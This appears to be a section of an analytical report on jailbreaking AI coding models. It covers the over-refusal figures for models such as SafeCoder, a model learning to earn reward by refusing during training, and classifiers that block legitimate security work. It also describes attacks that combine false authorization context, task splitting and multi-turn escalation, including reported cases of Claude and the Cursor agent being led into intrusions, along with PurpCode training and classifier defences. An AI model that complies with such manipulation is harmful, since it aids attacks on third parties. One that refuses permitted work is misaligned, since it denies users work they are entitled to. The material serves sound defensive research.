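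Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned the account, noting that the company had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file signatures, that would let others confirm the attack or look for it on their own systems. The share of work done by the AI was also hard to verify, and it depends on how one counts, because a few human decisions can matter more than thousands of automated steps.

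Even if every detail is accurate, one case can't measure the effect of combining the techniques. Nobody knows how often Claude would have complied if the same operators had used only the false context, only the divided tasks, or neither, which are the other three conditions needed to test stacking. Anthropic also noticed the campaign because it was large and active. Attackers whose combinations failed at the first message would have left little to report, so the case can't be used to calculate a success rate, which must count failures too.

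The case shows that skilled attackers thought the combination worth using, and that it worked well enough for a real operation. It also makes a newer finding from Anthropic's automated audit more worrying. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. But a model that rejects all such claims will turn away legitimate users, because a security professional and an attacker can make the same claim.

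False context may have worked again in August 2026. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions that attackers used the Cursor coding agent to target seven companies that month after persuading it that the intrusion was simulated. The article gives no source or details, so it is weak evidence.

### Training a model on known attacks

Developers can add jailbroken requests to refusal training, including any combinations of attack techniques they know about. The most detailed public example for code is *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B to go through a list of safety considerations before answering. They first fine-tuned it on examples of such reasoning whose final answers had passed automated checks. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt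 and receives a reward for those that pass.

A model that refuses to write code can't write insecure code, and early in training the models learned to score well by refusing. Liu and colleagues therefore gave a refusal only 0.8 of the full reward on secure-coding tasks. They also trained the models on ordinary programming problems and harmless security questions.

The 27,000 single-turn and 6,500 multi-turn jailbreak prompts came from templates, automated searches and conversations that gradually become more harmful. Many are meant to make the model write code with security holes, which is a different problem from malware. Only 16,000 of the single-turn prompts and 1,500 of the multi-turn ones are requests for help with malicious activity. The reinforcement learning used no multi-turn prompts, and only 8,000 of its 143,000 prompts concerned malicious activity.

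The table shows how often four models responded safely to malicious requests. All four had the same system prompt with safety instructions.

| Form of the request | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4 | PurpCode-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.8% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Public jailbreak templates | 96.3% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Templates generated with *h4rm3l* | 86.6% | 89.4% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
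| Multi-turn | 70.1% | 54.1% | 95.1% | 87.8% |

Three of the four models handled public templates more safely than plain requests, as many models did in the earlier comparisons on RMCBench. The fourth, PurpCode, did slightly worse with templates, but it had almost no room to improve because only 0.2% of its answers to plain requests were unsafe. In conversations, PurpCode's rate of unsafe answers rose to 12.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 was about as safe as with plain requests.

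Liu and colleagues suggest that PurpCode was weaker in conversations because its reinforcement learning was only single-turn. That is plausible, especially since Wahed and colleagues' models refused more malicious requests after training on MOCHA's data, but nobody tested this by training another version of PurpCode that included conversations. The multi-turn attack also writes each message in response to the model's last answer, so the four models did not receive the same messages.

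The tests partly overlap with the training. Liu and colleagues used *h4rm3l* to generate templates for both, and the public templates in the test come from collections that also supplied training prompts. The judges in training and testing were different models but used the same scoring instructions. PurpCode's results are therefore good evidence that training protects against familiar kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that it protects against new ones. Some *h4rm3l* prompts may combine several changes to the text, but the results don't separate prompts by number of techniques. They therefore can't show whether training on single techniques also protects against combinations.

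The table also can't show how much the training helped, because it leaves out the original Qwen2.5 model. To measure this, Liu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Safe responses to malicious requests by human red teams | 96.1% | 96.8% |
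| Harmless requests answered, of 750 that sound malicious | 90.1% | 97.9% |

On the first test, unsafe answers rose from 9 to 38. Liu and colleagues attribute this to randomness, because nearly all models score close to 100%. But the increase is more than four standard errors, so the choice of requests can't explain it. Randomness in training could still explain it, since another run might have produced a safer model, and Liu and colleagues report slight improvements at the larger size.

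Another explanation is that the training made the model more willing to answer in general. The share of harmless requests it wrongly turned down fell from 9.9% to 2.1%. When $D$ is calculated with safe responses in place of refusals, it is about 1,000 before the training and 1,200 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For plain requests, the 14-billion-parameter model seems to have become less cautious without getting clearly better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues report no before-and-after figures for jailbroken requests, where the training may have helped much more.

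All of these numbers need to be read alongside over-refusal tests. On safety alone, SafeCoder, an older training method in the same experiment, would have looked like the best defence because it gave safe responses to 99.5% of the cyberattack requests, but it answered only 26.3% of the harmless ones.

The larger PurpCode-32B answered 92.7% of the 750 harmless requests, compared with 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 92.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Liu and colleagues say that PurpCode over-refuses less than o4-mini, but the 0.2-point gap is only one or two requests. PurpCode had the highest score, 93.5%, on XSCode, a set of 589 harmless coding prompts that the researchers wrote. That score also requires the code to be secure, so it doesn't measure refusals alone. None of the harmless prompts came inside a jailbreak template, so the results don't establish whether PurpCode reacts to familiar templates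 or to the harmful requests inside them.

### What classifiers catch and what they block by mistake

A classifier that checks the model's output doesn't depend on how the request was worded, so it can flag ransomware whether the user asked for it directly or combined four jailbreak techniques. A classifier that checks the whole conversation can also connect parts that look harmless individually. Both must still classify code by its purpose, which is difficult because security professionals write many of the same programs as attackers.

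In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version of their classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, mostly about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Code is probably harder to classify, because so much of what an attacker needs also has everyday uses.

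For Fable 5.1, Anthropic measured recall, the share of harmful cyber examples that the classifiers flag, and reports that the result "fully saturate[s]" the test. A saturated test can't show how close the classifiers are to failing, and recall on a fixed set of examples doesn't measure resistance to someone trying to avoid detection. The attacks by outside testers are better evidence of that resistance.

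Published figures on blocking mostly describe how often classifiers fire, not how often they are wrong. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the first version's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that over 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the classifiers on Opus 5 fire 85% less often than Fable's. Together these figures imply that Opus 5's classifiers fire in fewer than 0.75% of sessions, if both models had the same mix of users.

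Most of those blocks are probably mistakes or borderline cases, simply because malicious users are rare. If a share $m$ of sessions is malicious, and the classifier flags a share $d$ of malicious sessions and $f$ of harmless ones, the chance that a flagged session is malicious is

$$\frac{d\,m}{d\,m+f(1-m)} .$$

If one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 1% of the flagged sessions would be malicious. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%, while improving detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change it.

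Harmless requests being blocked mostly affects people who do legitimate security work. To measure this, Anthropic took a sample of cyber-related sessions from older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many each classifier would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wide safety margin because the underlying model is more capable, and accepts that the classifiers will still block some harmless work.

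Block rates can also fall because the rules change, without the classifier becoming more accurate. Fable 5.1 allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocked, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. This change accounts for some of the fall in blocks. Rule changes may also explain part of the drop with Fable 5.2, which in early testing blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, or 55% fewer overall. If there were no other kinds of block, cybersecurity made up about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Checking that would require running the same attacks against both versions, with the same number of attempts.

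Where classifiers are in use, researchers testing combined techniques need to count refusals and blocks separately, and also score whatever the replacement model writes. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 40% of malicious requests with one technique and 60% with two, but the second technique makes the conversation look more suspicious, so the classifiers miss 2% of the answers instead of 5%. The share of requests that produce a harmful answer from the main model falls from 2% to 1.2%. An experiment that recorded only the model's refusals would make the combination look more harmful.
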